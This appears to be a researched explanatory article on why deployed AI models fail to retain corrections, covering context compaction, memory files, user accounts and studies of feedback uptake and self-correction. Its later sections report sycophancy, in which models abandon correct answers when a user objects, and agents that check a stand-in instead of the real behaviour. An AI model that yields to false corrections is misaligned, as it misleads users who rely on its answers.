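# Failure of deployed AI models to improve from experience and correction

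## What would it mean for a deployed model to learn from experience?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that customers use. Deployed models often repeat a mistake after a user has corrected it. They start each new conversation without what they learned in the last one, and they lack the familiarity with a codebase or an organization that an employee builds up over months. Researchers usually discuss this problem in terms of continual learning, the ability to keep learning new things without losing earlier knowledge. How serious the problem looks depends a good deal on what counts as learning, because people in the field use the word for at least four different things.

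Suppose a programmer is working with a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on her computer. She asks it to run a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The script fails because the test database still holds data from an earlier attempt, so she tells the agent to reset it before each migration. The agent does so, and the script works.

### Weights, context and session

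A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, divides development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with more specific datasets and with rewards for good answers. The developer then adds the surrounding software and releases the product.

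Once a model is deployed, using it does not change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a model that it did a good job. The praise has no effect on the weights. A programmer's correction has no effect on them either. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, attributes the fixed weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Updating also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. If the weights stay fixed, any adaptation has to come through the input.

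That input is usually called the context, which is all the text a model can read while it produces an answer. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) treats a model as a function that takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs another. The context window is a hard limit on how many tokens the model can take in. Anthropic says the limit is one million tokens for its recent Claude models.

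The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and saved notes. Tirmazi and colleagues describe the loop that most popular coding agents share. The harness starts a record with standing instructions and a description of the tools, adds the user's message, and sends the whole record to the model. The model returns some text and may also return a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The harness carries out the request, appends the result and sends the whole record again, repeating this until the model returns an answer without a tool request. One user message can set off dozens of these rounds.

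Between rounds the model retains nothing. A guide to agentic coding from Fred Hutch (2025), a research centre in Seattle, describes each query as effectively stateless, with the context serving as the agent's short-term memory. If the agent resets the database before a second migration ten minutes later, it does so because the harness included the programmer's sentence in the text it sent for that step. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same. It is fast and can take just one sentence, but it lasts only as long as that sentence stays in the record.

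### What compaction can do to an instruction

A session is one continuous conversation or task, and a long one outgrows the context window. Harnesses handle this through compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the work so far when the record nears the limit, then replaces the record with the summary. The full transcript usually stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Returning to the transcript for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary, each summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to generate with Claude Fable 5.

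The model has to write the summary before anyone knows what the next request will be. If the programmer spends two hours on a payment form after her remark about migrations, the summary may cover the payment form in detail and leave out the remark.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often this happens. They took 44 real coding sessions that had gone through at least one compaction, used a language model to pick out 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand, and had a model judge whether each one survived into the next summary. About 19% were lost, or 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family. The summaries lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The migration rule is an instruction about how to work.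 Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover what it is building from the files on disk, whereas a rule about how to behave, typed into the conversation, may exist nowhere else.

Repeated compaction compounds the loss because each summary draws on the one before. In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild software under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the rules and the tenth left out 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models now have successors, and Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries.

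### The next session

When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the agent starts with the same weights and an empty conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes sessions as independent in this way. The correction about the migration rule has no effect in the new session unless something stored the rule and puts it back into the context.

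Saved notes exist for this purpose. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, the programmer can write the rule into a file called CLAUDE.md in her project's top-level directory. The harness loads the file at the start of every session and rereads it from disk after each compaction. The model can also write its own notes, and user corrections are one of the four kinds it is meant to record. But it chooses what to keep, and it does not write a note in every session.

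Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, in May 2026 the feature was off by default, skipped short sessions, and updated in the background once a session had been idle for a while. A programmer who corrected Codex and immediately opened a new session could therefore find the correction missing even with the feature on. OpenAI advises customers to use an instruction file for rules that must always apply.

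### Four things called learning

| What changes | Where the migration rule ends up | How long it can last | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour within one conversation | In the context | Until compaction drops it or the session ends | The current session |
| Text saved for later sessions | In a file outside the model | Until someone edits or deletes the file | Any session that loads the file |
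| The weights, for one user or firm | In a private set of weights | Until later training overwrites it | That user or firm |
| A later model version, trained on many users' data | Perhaps nowhere: one example among a great many | The life of that version | All customers |

A firm can make private weight updates without changing the base model by training an adapter, a small add-on set of weights. Transformer notes that Google lets customers do this with its Gemini models. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested training the adapter while the agent works. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 109 tasks in four environments, including issues in one code repository and faulty queries on one database. For each task, they scored a first batch of 16 attempts before using the attempts and their outcomes to update the context, the adapter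 or both.

Mean success was 28.8% without adaptation. Keeping past attempts in the context raised it to 49.4% under the best policy for choosing them, and also training the adapter raised it to 51.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the text kept in context. That might not hold for a much larger model, or when the feedback is a user's remark instead of an automatic grade.

Developers also gather feedback from users and fine-tune later versions on it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so a company's models do learn from use from one version to the next. But the next version should not absorb the programmer's rule literally, since another firm may keep data in its test database on purpose. It could usefully learn a more general habit, such as checking the state of a test database before running a migration on it.

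Some writers would reserve the word "learning" for changes in the weights. Transformer defines it that way. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare saved notes to a diary: someone who has written a lesson down has it only on consulting the diary, while someone who has absorbed it has it everywhere. They support the comparison with a theorem. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts and the agent must handle every pair of them correctly. Suppose also that a model with fixed weights, given stored examples to read, gets at most a share *a* of the unseen pairs right. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated error, the store must then hold at least

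(1 − δ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

examples. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs, and if *a* is one half and the target is 90%, the store needs 152 of them. A system that trains its weights can need far fewer, because its requirement grows with the complexity of the underlying rule and not with the number of pairs, provided the rule is of a kind the system can learn.

Xu and colleagues accept that the bound disappears when the model can work out unseen pairs from what it reads, and they offer no validation on a frontier model. The migration rule is about as easy a case as there is, because it fits in one sentence and a capable model that reads the sentence can act on it. The diary objection has more force for tacit familiarity, the working knowledge that people gain by doing a job and mostly never write down. A model can't save this knowledge as a note if nobody knows how to put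 it into words.

### Stateless and stateful systems

A test can set aside the dispute over the word "learning". *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve over a series of related tasks. It evaluates the model and harness together and allows any mechanism for improvement. Let xₜ be the task at position *t* in the series, rₜ the score the system receives on it, and π the rule by which the system picks its response. A stateless system responds according to π(xₜ), using only the current task, while a stateful system responds according to π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier tasks and their scores.

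Suppose the third task was the migration that failed and the fifth is another migration. A stateless system treats the fifth as if the third had never happened, so it cannot improve over the series, however capable it is. A stateful system can improve, but won't necessarily. To measure whether it does, researchers run the same system with and without state and call the difference in score the gain.

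The record of past experience can be a long conversation in the context, a folder of notes or an updated adapter. The same model with the same weights can be part of a stateless or a stateful system, depending on its harness. For an agent with saved notes, *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses the output as a function, with fixed weights, of the agent's current observation combined with whatever a search of its notes returns. Past experience can therefore affect the output only through that search, and if the search returns nothing, the agent behaves as if it had no notes.

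A record of the past can also mislead, so learning from experience has to include dropping lessons that no longer hold. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned false. Frontier systems from the first half of 2026 often stuck with early wrong conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The programmer's rule could also go out of date, for instance if her team adopted a tool that builds a clean database for every run.

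### Not kept, not found, not applied

Suppose that a week later the agent runs a migration without the reset. The programmer sees a repeated mistake, which could have any of three causes.

The lesson may have been lost because compaction left it out, or because the session ended before she or the model wrote it to a file. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for an instruction that disappears after compaction lists this among the likely causes, and the fix is to put the instruction in a file.

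The lesson may have been saved but not found. Claude Code keeps its notes in topic files, which are listed in an index. When a session starts, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, but the model has to open the topic files itself. If a note about migrations is in a file on testing, an agent that starts a migration without opening that file won't see the note. The agent also can't read the note on the programmer's second computer, because the files stay on the machine where the agent wrote them.

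The agent may also have had the rule in its context and not applied it. Anthropic warns that the model treats instruction files as context, not enforced configuration, and is not guaranteed to follow them strictly, especially when instructions are vague or conflict. For a step that must happen every time, the company recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. A hook that resets the database would solve the programmer's problem through code she wrote, without the agent learning anything.

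With a full log of the session, she could tell which failure occurred. If the rule is in no summary or file, it was not saved. If it is in a file but not in the text the model received before running the migration, the agent did not find it. If it was in that text, the agent failed to apply it. A test that only counts how often a mistake recurs cannot distinguish these failures, and a better memory store would not help an agent that had already received the rule.

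## What have users observed, and how does it compare with a new employee?

Few users keep full logs, and the observations that drew attention to this problem came from people describing their own work. The most influential account is a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting, and co-write essays passage by passage. He rated the models "5/10" at these tasks, although the tasks were short and self-contained and involved only language.

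He was more bothered that the score did not rise. He could adjust the instructions, but he found no way to give the general feedback he gives his human editors, who had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks no student would learn to play this way, however much the teacher improved the notes.

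When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. Its next suggestions were good, through in-context learning, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. In Claude Code, the agent would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary produced by compaction left out the reason for it.

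The essay set off a wide debate. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel some months later, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel questioned the value of training skills into models ahead of time.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in October 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said you can't tell the models something and expect them to remember it, because they restart from zero tokens each time. He compared a person's waking day to a context window filling up, and suggested that sleep distils some of that context into the brain. Models have no such phase, but he imagined one that would review the day's events, generate practice material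 from them and train an adapter for each user.

Karpathy also described what a model retains from training as a hazy recollection, and its context as closer to working memory. Patel quantified the difference using Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights amount to about 0.07 bits per training token, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token it reads in context, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not useful knowledge, but they fit Patel's experience that one rewritten paragraph could immediately change the next suggestion.

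Karpathy's main example is harder to classify. He was writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines covering every step of building a small chatbot. He wrote his own routine for coordinating eight GPUs, but the coding models kept proposing the standard component instead. He attributed this to the models having too much memory of how people usually write such code. If he is right, the models may have followed habits from training even with his routine in context, and better memory between sessions would not fix that.

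Users outside software made the same complaint. For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations in the first half of 2025. A corporate lawyer told them that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but did not learn from her edits and repeated the same mistakes. They describe this failure to learn as the core barrier to wider use of AI in companies. That conclusion needs some caution because the report relies heavily on interviews and users' own ratings. Sukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, also objects that the report's framing supports a technical standard its authors promote.

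### How much a better user could recover

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that at least some of this was a "Skill Issue", meaning Patel could have got more out of the tools. If a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to correct the model, he could collect good examples and load them at the start of every session. A comment in the code could explain why an optimisation is there, so that an agent considering removing it would see the reason. Mowshowitz also doubted the saxophone analogy, because a model's notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as he likes. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, thought the limits existed only for people who were not fully using the technology.

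Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning was unsolved. He had run into the compaction problem himself and did not know whether code comments would fix it yet. He expected memory features and adapters to handle preferences, but not to enable radical changes. His remedies for the essay and the optimisation require a person to notice what is worth keeping and put it where the model will read it, whereas Patel's editors do this for themselves. Mowshowitz therefore makes a good case that users can recover much of what a session loses, but he doesn't contradict Patel's claim that the models fail to accumulate experience on their own.

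Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Patel's essay that fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, though nobody offered this as an easy feature. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. Models judged their own work less reliably and needed more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. He also doubted that learning was usually the bottleneck, and thought that programming agents in mid-2025 failed more often because they were confused or bad at working in steps.

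### Accounts from 2026

The agents soon improved. Karpathy wrote 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but agents wrote 80% of it in December, according to the news site The Decoder. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent.

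This is a striking change, but it is weak evidence that agents had started to learn from their users. Karpathy credited better models, and a programmer who had never used an agent before December would have benefited from them about as much as one who had spent the autumn correcting agents. Users also have few chances to find out whether corrections last when an agent rarely needs correcting.

Users also report that models have become better at using saved notes. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that earlier models brought up notes where they did not belong. In the author's experience, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still did this and always mentioned an irrelevant note about apples, which Claude ignored. The author expected notes and longer contexts to together provide a useful, if unglamorous, form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

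Patel still held his view in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he retold the saxophone story, but now each student writes notes for the next, much as agents save their own notes between sessions. He still doubts that any text would let the next student play well at the first try, and he expects the same to hold for many workplace skills. The saxophone example favours his view because playing depends on breath and muscle. For a task that depends on words, such as cleaning up a transcript, a file of good examples seems a much closer substitute for practice.

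### A measured learning curve for new staff

Patel's comparison assumes that employees get better with time. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides figures for one occupation. It studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Support sessions averaged 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem. The study tested an AI assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested replies to some of the workers. The data on workers without the assistant show how people ordinarily improve at this job with experience.

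New workers resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. Without the assistant, they reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a rise of nearly 40%. Some of that rise may come from weaker workers leaving, since about 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year by industry estimates. Workers who had the assistant from their first day reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months.

Occasional outages of the assistant, lasting minutes or hours, let the researchers check whether workers kept what they had gained from it. During outages, its users still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. The benefit was small after one month of use and larger after three. It appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. The comparison resembles a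 stateless run, and a coding agent tested the same way, without its notes and conversation, would perform as it did on its first day.

The assistant acquired workplace experience through training. Its developer fine-tuned it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of top performers, which reflected habits that these workers applied without spelling them out. The assistant then passed some of this experience on to newcomers. The updates did not make it noticeably more helpful during the study. Workers who joined later, and so used a more recently updated version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had.

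How much an employee's improvement matters also depends on how good the model is at the start. Patel accepts that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks. Suppose a model resolved 2.2 problems an hour from the first day and never improved. If unassisted workers improve at a roughly steady rate, a new worker would catch up after about five months. With turnover this high, many would have left by then and taken what they had learned with them.

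### What an employee has that a session lacks

The most obvious difference is that a new employee retains what she learns. A support worker who solves a payroll problem on Monday can apply that knowledge on Tuesday, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

She also has some choice about what to practise. She can try a new way of calming an angry customer, see how the customer reacts, and use it again if it works. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers who followed the assistant's advice learned more because they saw the results first-hand. An AI agent can also experiment within a session, but it keeps only the results recorded in its notes.

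Other people tell a new employee things she would not have known to ask about. At the software company, managers met each worker once a week and might explain a fix for a new bug or the effect of a tax change. An AI agent can search files or ask its user questions, but the models Karpathy described in early 2026 often acted on wrong assumptions without asking for clarification.

A new employee's results also affect her pay, while a bad session has no comparable effect on a deployed model. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay.

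The study cannot separate the effects of these conditions. The coaching was often poor, with managers reviewing only a small share of conversations and often pointing to a weak number, such as a long handling time, without explaining how to improve it. Workers without the assistant still got better. People can evidently improve with the kind of loose feedback that Patel could not get a model to use.

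Mowshowitz fairly objects to the whole comparison because firms invest far more in people than in adapting a model. For years, many employees cost more than they bring in, and an American doctor first needs a college degree, medical school and a residency. Patel's hundred hours are small by that standard, but they are still a lot of personal attention. A manager who met an employee for an hour a week would need about two years to match them.

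### What anecdotes cannot show

Patel wrote that Claude Code "often" reversed an optimisation after compaction, but he did not report how many times it kept one. People are probably more likely to notice a repeated mistake than a correction that lasted. When an agent's work improves over several months, the user may have learned to write better instructions, or the provider may have released a better model, as Karpathy's experience in late 2025 illustrates.

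Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. He recommends comparing runs of the same agent with and without memory. Patel had no such comparison for his transcript tool. Comparing the model with his editors can't isolate the effect of memory, because they differ from the model in many other ways. In a controlled test, researchers can keep the model version and instructions fixed, repeat the task many times, and count how many corrections last and how many fail.

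## Does a model fix an error when the user points it out?

In the simplest controlled test, a user points out an error and the researcher checks for uptake of the correction, meaning whether the model's next answer fixes the error. The test does not cover whether the fix lasts for the rest of the conversation.

Suppose the programmer tells her agent that a migration failed because of old data in the test database. The agent may clear the data and run the migration successfully. It may also apologise and run the same failing command again, or delete sample records that another test needs along with the old data. If she is wrong, and the real cause was a misspelt column name that the agent had already found, accepting her explanation means replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

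A model's apology is poor evidence that it has corrected its error. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) challenged several small open models by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession. But on one set of exam questions, it corrected only 34% of its wrong answers and abandoned 20% of its right ones.

A model can also revise its answer without fixing the error. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models feedback after each failed attempt at a task. In one task, GPT-5.2 was instructed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline off-topic questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, and the feedback pointed out that it should have declined. The model's next four attempts kept the argument about painting and changed only the side job they recommended,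 for example from live event painting to pet portraits. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash passed on its fourth attempt.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 such revisions from four benchmarks. Of these, 44% met every point in the feedback, 34% met some and 22% met none. Many revisions that met every point still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. Such failures were more common on tasks with many separate criteria than in coding.

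### Ten rounds of near-ideal feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model improves when the feedback is about as good as it can be. One model, the solver, answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model wrote feedback, and the solver tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in context. The solver repeated this until it was right or had used ten rounds. In the main experiment, the second model was GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It could explain which step had gone wrong, but a filter masked the final answer if the feedback gave it away.

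The solvers were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They worked on nine tasks:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA)
- multiple-choice exams across many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro)
- graduate-level science (GPQA)
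- multiplication of five-digit numbers, in the ordinary way and under the rules of base 16

Accuracy generally rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with a target, the accuracy of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% short of the target on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. Both Claude solvers were nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver got above 20% on the base-16 version. Detailed feedback helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

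Most surprisingly, the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions, round after round. A solver that never repeated a rejected answer would get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt.

To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the Claude solvers had not solved after ten rounds. Human checkers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. On the four tasks they report, between 62.8% and 100% of these failures were "feedback resistance", in which the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver did not use it correctly. Most of the rest came from poor feedback, even though the model giving it had the answer. Poor feedback accounted for about 30% of the failures on MMLU Pro.

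They then tested several possible causes:

- Confidence. Solvers that gave their first answer with high probability were no more resistant than others.
- Familiarity. Llama 3.3 showed no consistent pattern between its accuracy on a subject and the number of people who read about that subject on Wikipedia.
- Complexity. Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
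- Particular questions. Different solvers got stuck on different ones, so a few unusually hard questions could not explain the result.

Making the solver's output more random with each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding those the solver had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. The filter masked the answer, so even a solver that accepted the criticism had to redo the mathematics, and it may not have been able to. This seems to have happened on the base-16 task.

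### Feedback that names what is missing

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, got much better results by telling models after each attempt which requirements their answer had failed. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met them all. Over five turns, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and that of GPT-5 from 27.5% to 79.0%. Small models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 1.4% to 30.1%.

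A failed checklist item states what a good answer must contain, so much of the correction is already worked out for the model. When Lee and colleagues supplied only half the items, the models addressed those but struggled with the rest.

Yen and colleagues found much the same with newer models and, unlike most tests of uptake, also measured how well models did when they started afresh without feedback. On tasks that required specialised knowledge, they counted how many of the criteria failed in a first attempt were met in the best later attempt. Models repaired 73.8% of these failures when given critiques from a model that could see the grading criteria, 36.8% when the critiques came from a model that could not, and 34.4% when told only that they had failed. Models that started afresh without feedback repaired 36.5%. Some of what looks like uptake is therefore the luck of trying again, and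 on these tasks neither a bare verdict nor a critique written without the grading criteria added to it.

### Coding agents and test failures

Programmers often correct their agents. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back in nearly half of the turns. Agents also get automatic feedback when tests fail.

Telling a model only that it failed helps more in coding than in other tasks, at least for a strong model. Yen and colleagues found that this feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on two coding benchmarks by 17 to 26 points compared with the same number of independent attempts. They think the model could work out for itself why its code had failed. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained almost nothing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents told whether each submission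 was correct made 90% of their total improvement by the fifth submission, while agents without that information needed up to 14.

Some models submit the same code again. Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a likely reason. In six small models, keeping a failed command and its error message in the context made the model more likely to write that command again. The models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the context, regardless of the message that followed it. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, including failed commands.

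*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* comes closest to the programmer's situation. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on 61 tasks in existing code repositories. Each task began with a rough request and added requirements in stages. In one task, the agent had to add connecting lines to a drawing application, and each line had to follow a shape when the user dragged it. If a line stayed in its old place, the agent received a report of the failure and had up to two chances to fix it before the next stage.

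With these reports, the models completed 64.1% of tasks, compared with 51.6% when they received only the new requests. The benefit varied widely among models. Grok 4.6 rose from 37.7% to 63.9%, while GPT-6 Astra, which had less room to improve, rose from 68.9% to 72.1%.

However, only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within the two revisions. This figure somewhat understates the agents' ability to make repairs, because requirements accumulate. A fault that is never fixed makes every later stage fail too, so one stuck task can count several times. But even when an agent fixed the reported fault, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

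Feng and colleagues also found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or had tested a stand-in instead. For example, an agent might confirm that an internal function worked while the live service was still using the old code. Such failures look easier to fix than the unexplained resistance in *Feedback Friction*, because a user can tell the agent to try to reproduce the reported problem before and after its repair.

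The solvers that Jiang and colleagues tested are now well behind the best models, but the results from October 2026 support their main finding that accurate feedback raises success but still leaves many errors in place. The problem is now smaller for the best models, which rarely resubmit the same answer and can reach a good score on many tasks before anyone corrects them.

### Can a model find its own errors?

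Users can't always say what is wrong, and may just ask the model to check its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. After two rounds of review, accuracy was lower for every model on every benchmark they tried. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on commonsense questions after a single review.

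Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the true answers to decide when the model should stop, so it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Without the true answers, the gains disappeared. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Early results for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were also disappointing, even though these models often check themselves along the way. *First Try Matters* (2025) found, across eight reasoning models, that final accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the first answer the model reached in its working. In *RefineBench*, when models had to improve their answers without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve.

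The main difficulty was finding the error. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, without saying which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models often missed errors in their own output that they caught when the same errors appeared as someone else's work. On average, they missed 64.5% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error was often enough to start a correction.

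By June 2026, self-correction had become more useful. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that reviewing their own answers improved their average score on every benchmark. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

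The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule, though its explanation has held up better. A model can correct itself when it can check its answer, but otherwise gains much less from trying. The strongest models also have less to gain from reviewing their answers, perhaps because they already check their work before answering.

### Why true and false corrections belong in the same test

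In *Feedback Friction*, the solver received feedback only when its answer was wrong, so its accuracy could not fall even if it accepted every objection. But real users sometimes object to correct answers. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it defers too readily to a user's view, and *Are You Sure?* showed in 2023 that challenging a model could lower its accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user then disputes every answer, suggesting the right answer where the model was wrong and a wrong answer where it was right.

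| Model | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20 |
| Never yields | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Accepts 90% of true and 10% of false corrections | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 90 |

Testing a model with only true corrections, or only false ones, can't show whether it distinguishes between them. A model that accepts every correction would get a perfect score on the first test and zero on the second, and a model that rejects every correction would get the reverse.

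Ook Lee gives a formula for the combined effect. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a challenge, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

For the model that always yields, this is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, a fall of 60 points.

Lee measured these rates for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,000 exam questions, of which it initially got 66% right. After the "Are you sure?" challenge, which contained no new information, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057). With replies limited to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and accuracy did not rise. A test that cuts replies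 short can therefore make a challenge look useless or harmful when it would have helped.

Lee challenged every answer, but real users object more often when an answer is wrong. An objection helps on average when *p*, the share of objections that are justified, is greater than *k*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with full replies, that threshold is 24%. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a much worse case, in which a model trained for chemistry abandoned 22–32% of its right answers when told it was wrong and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, roughly four in five objections would have to be justified for objecting to help on average.

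### Yielding in current models

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested larger and more recent models on multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the user always suggested a different answer from the model's own, and half of these suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time.

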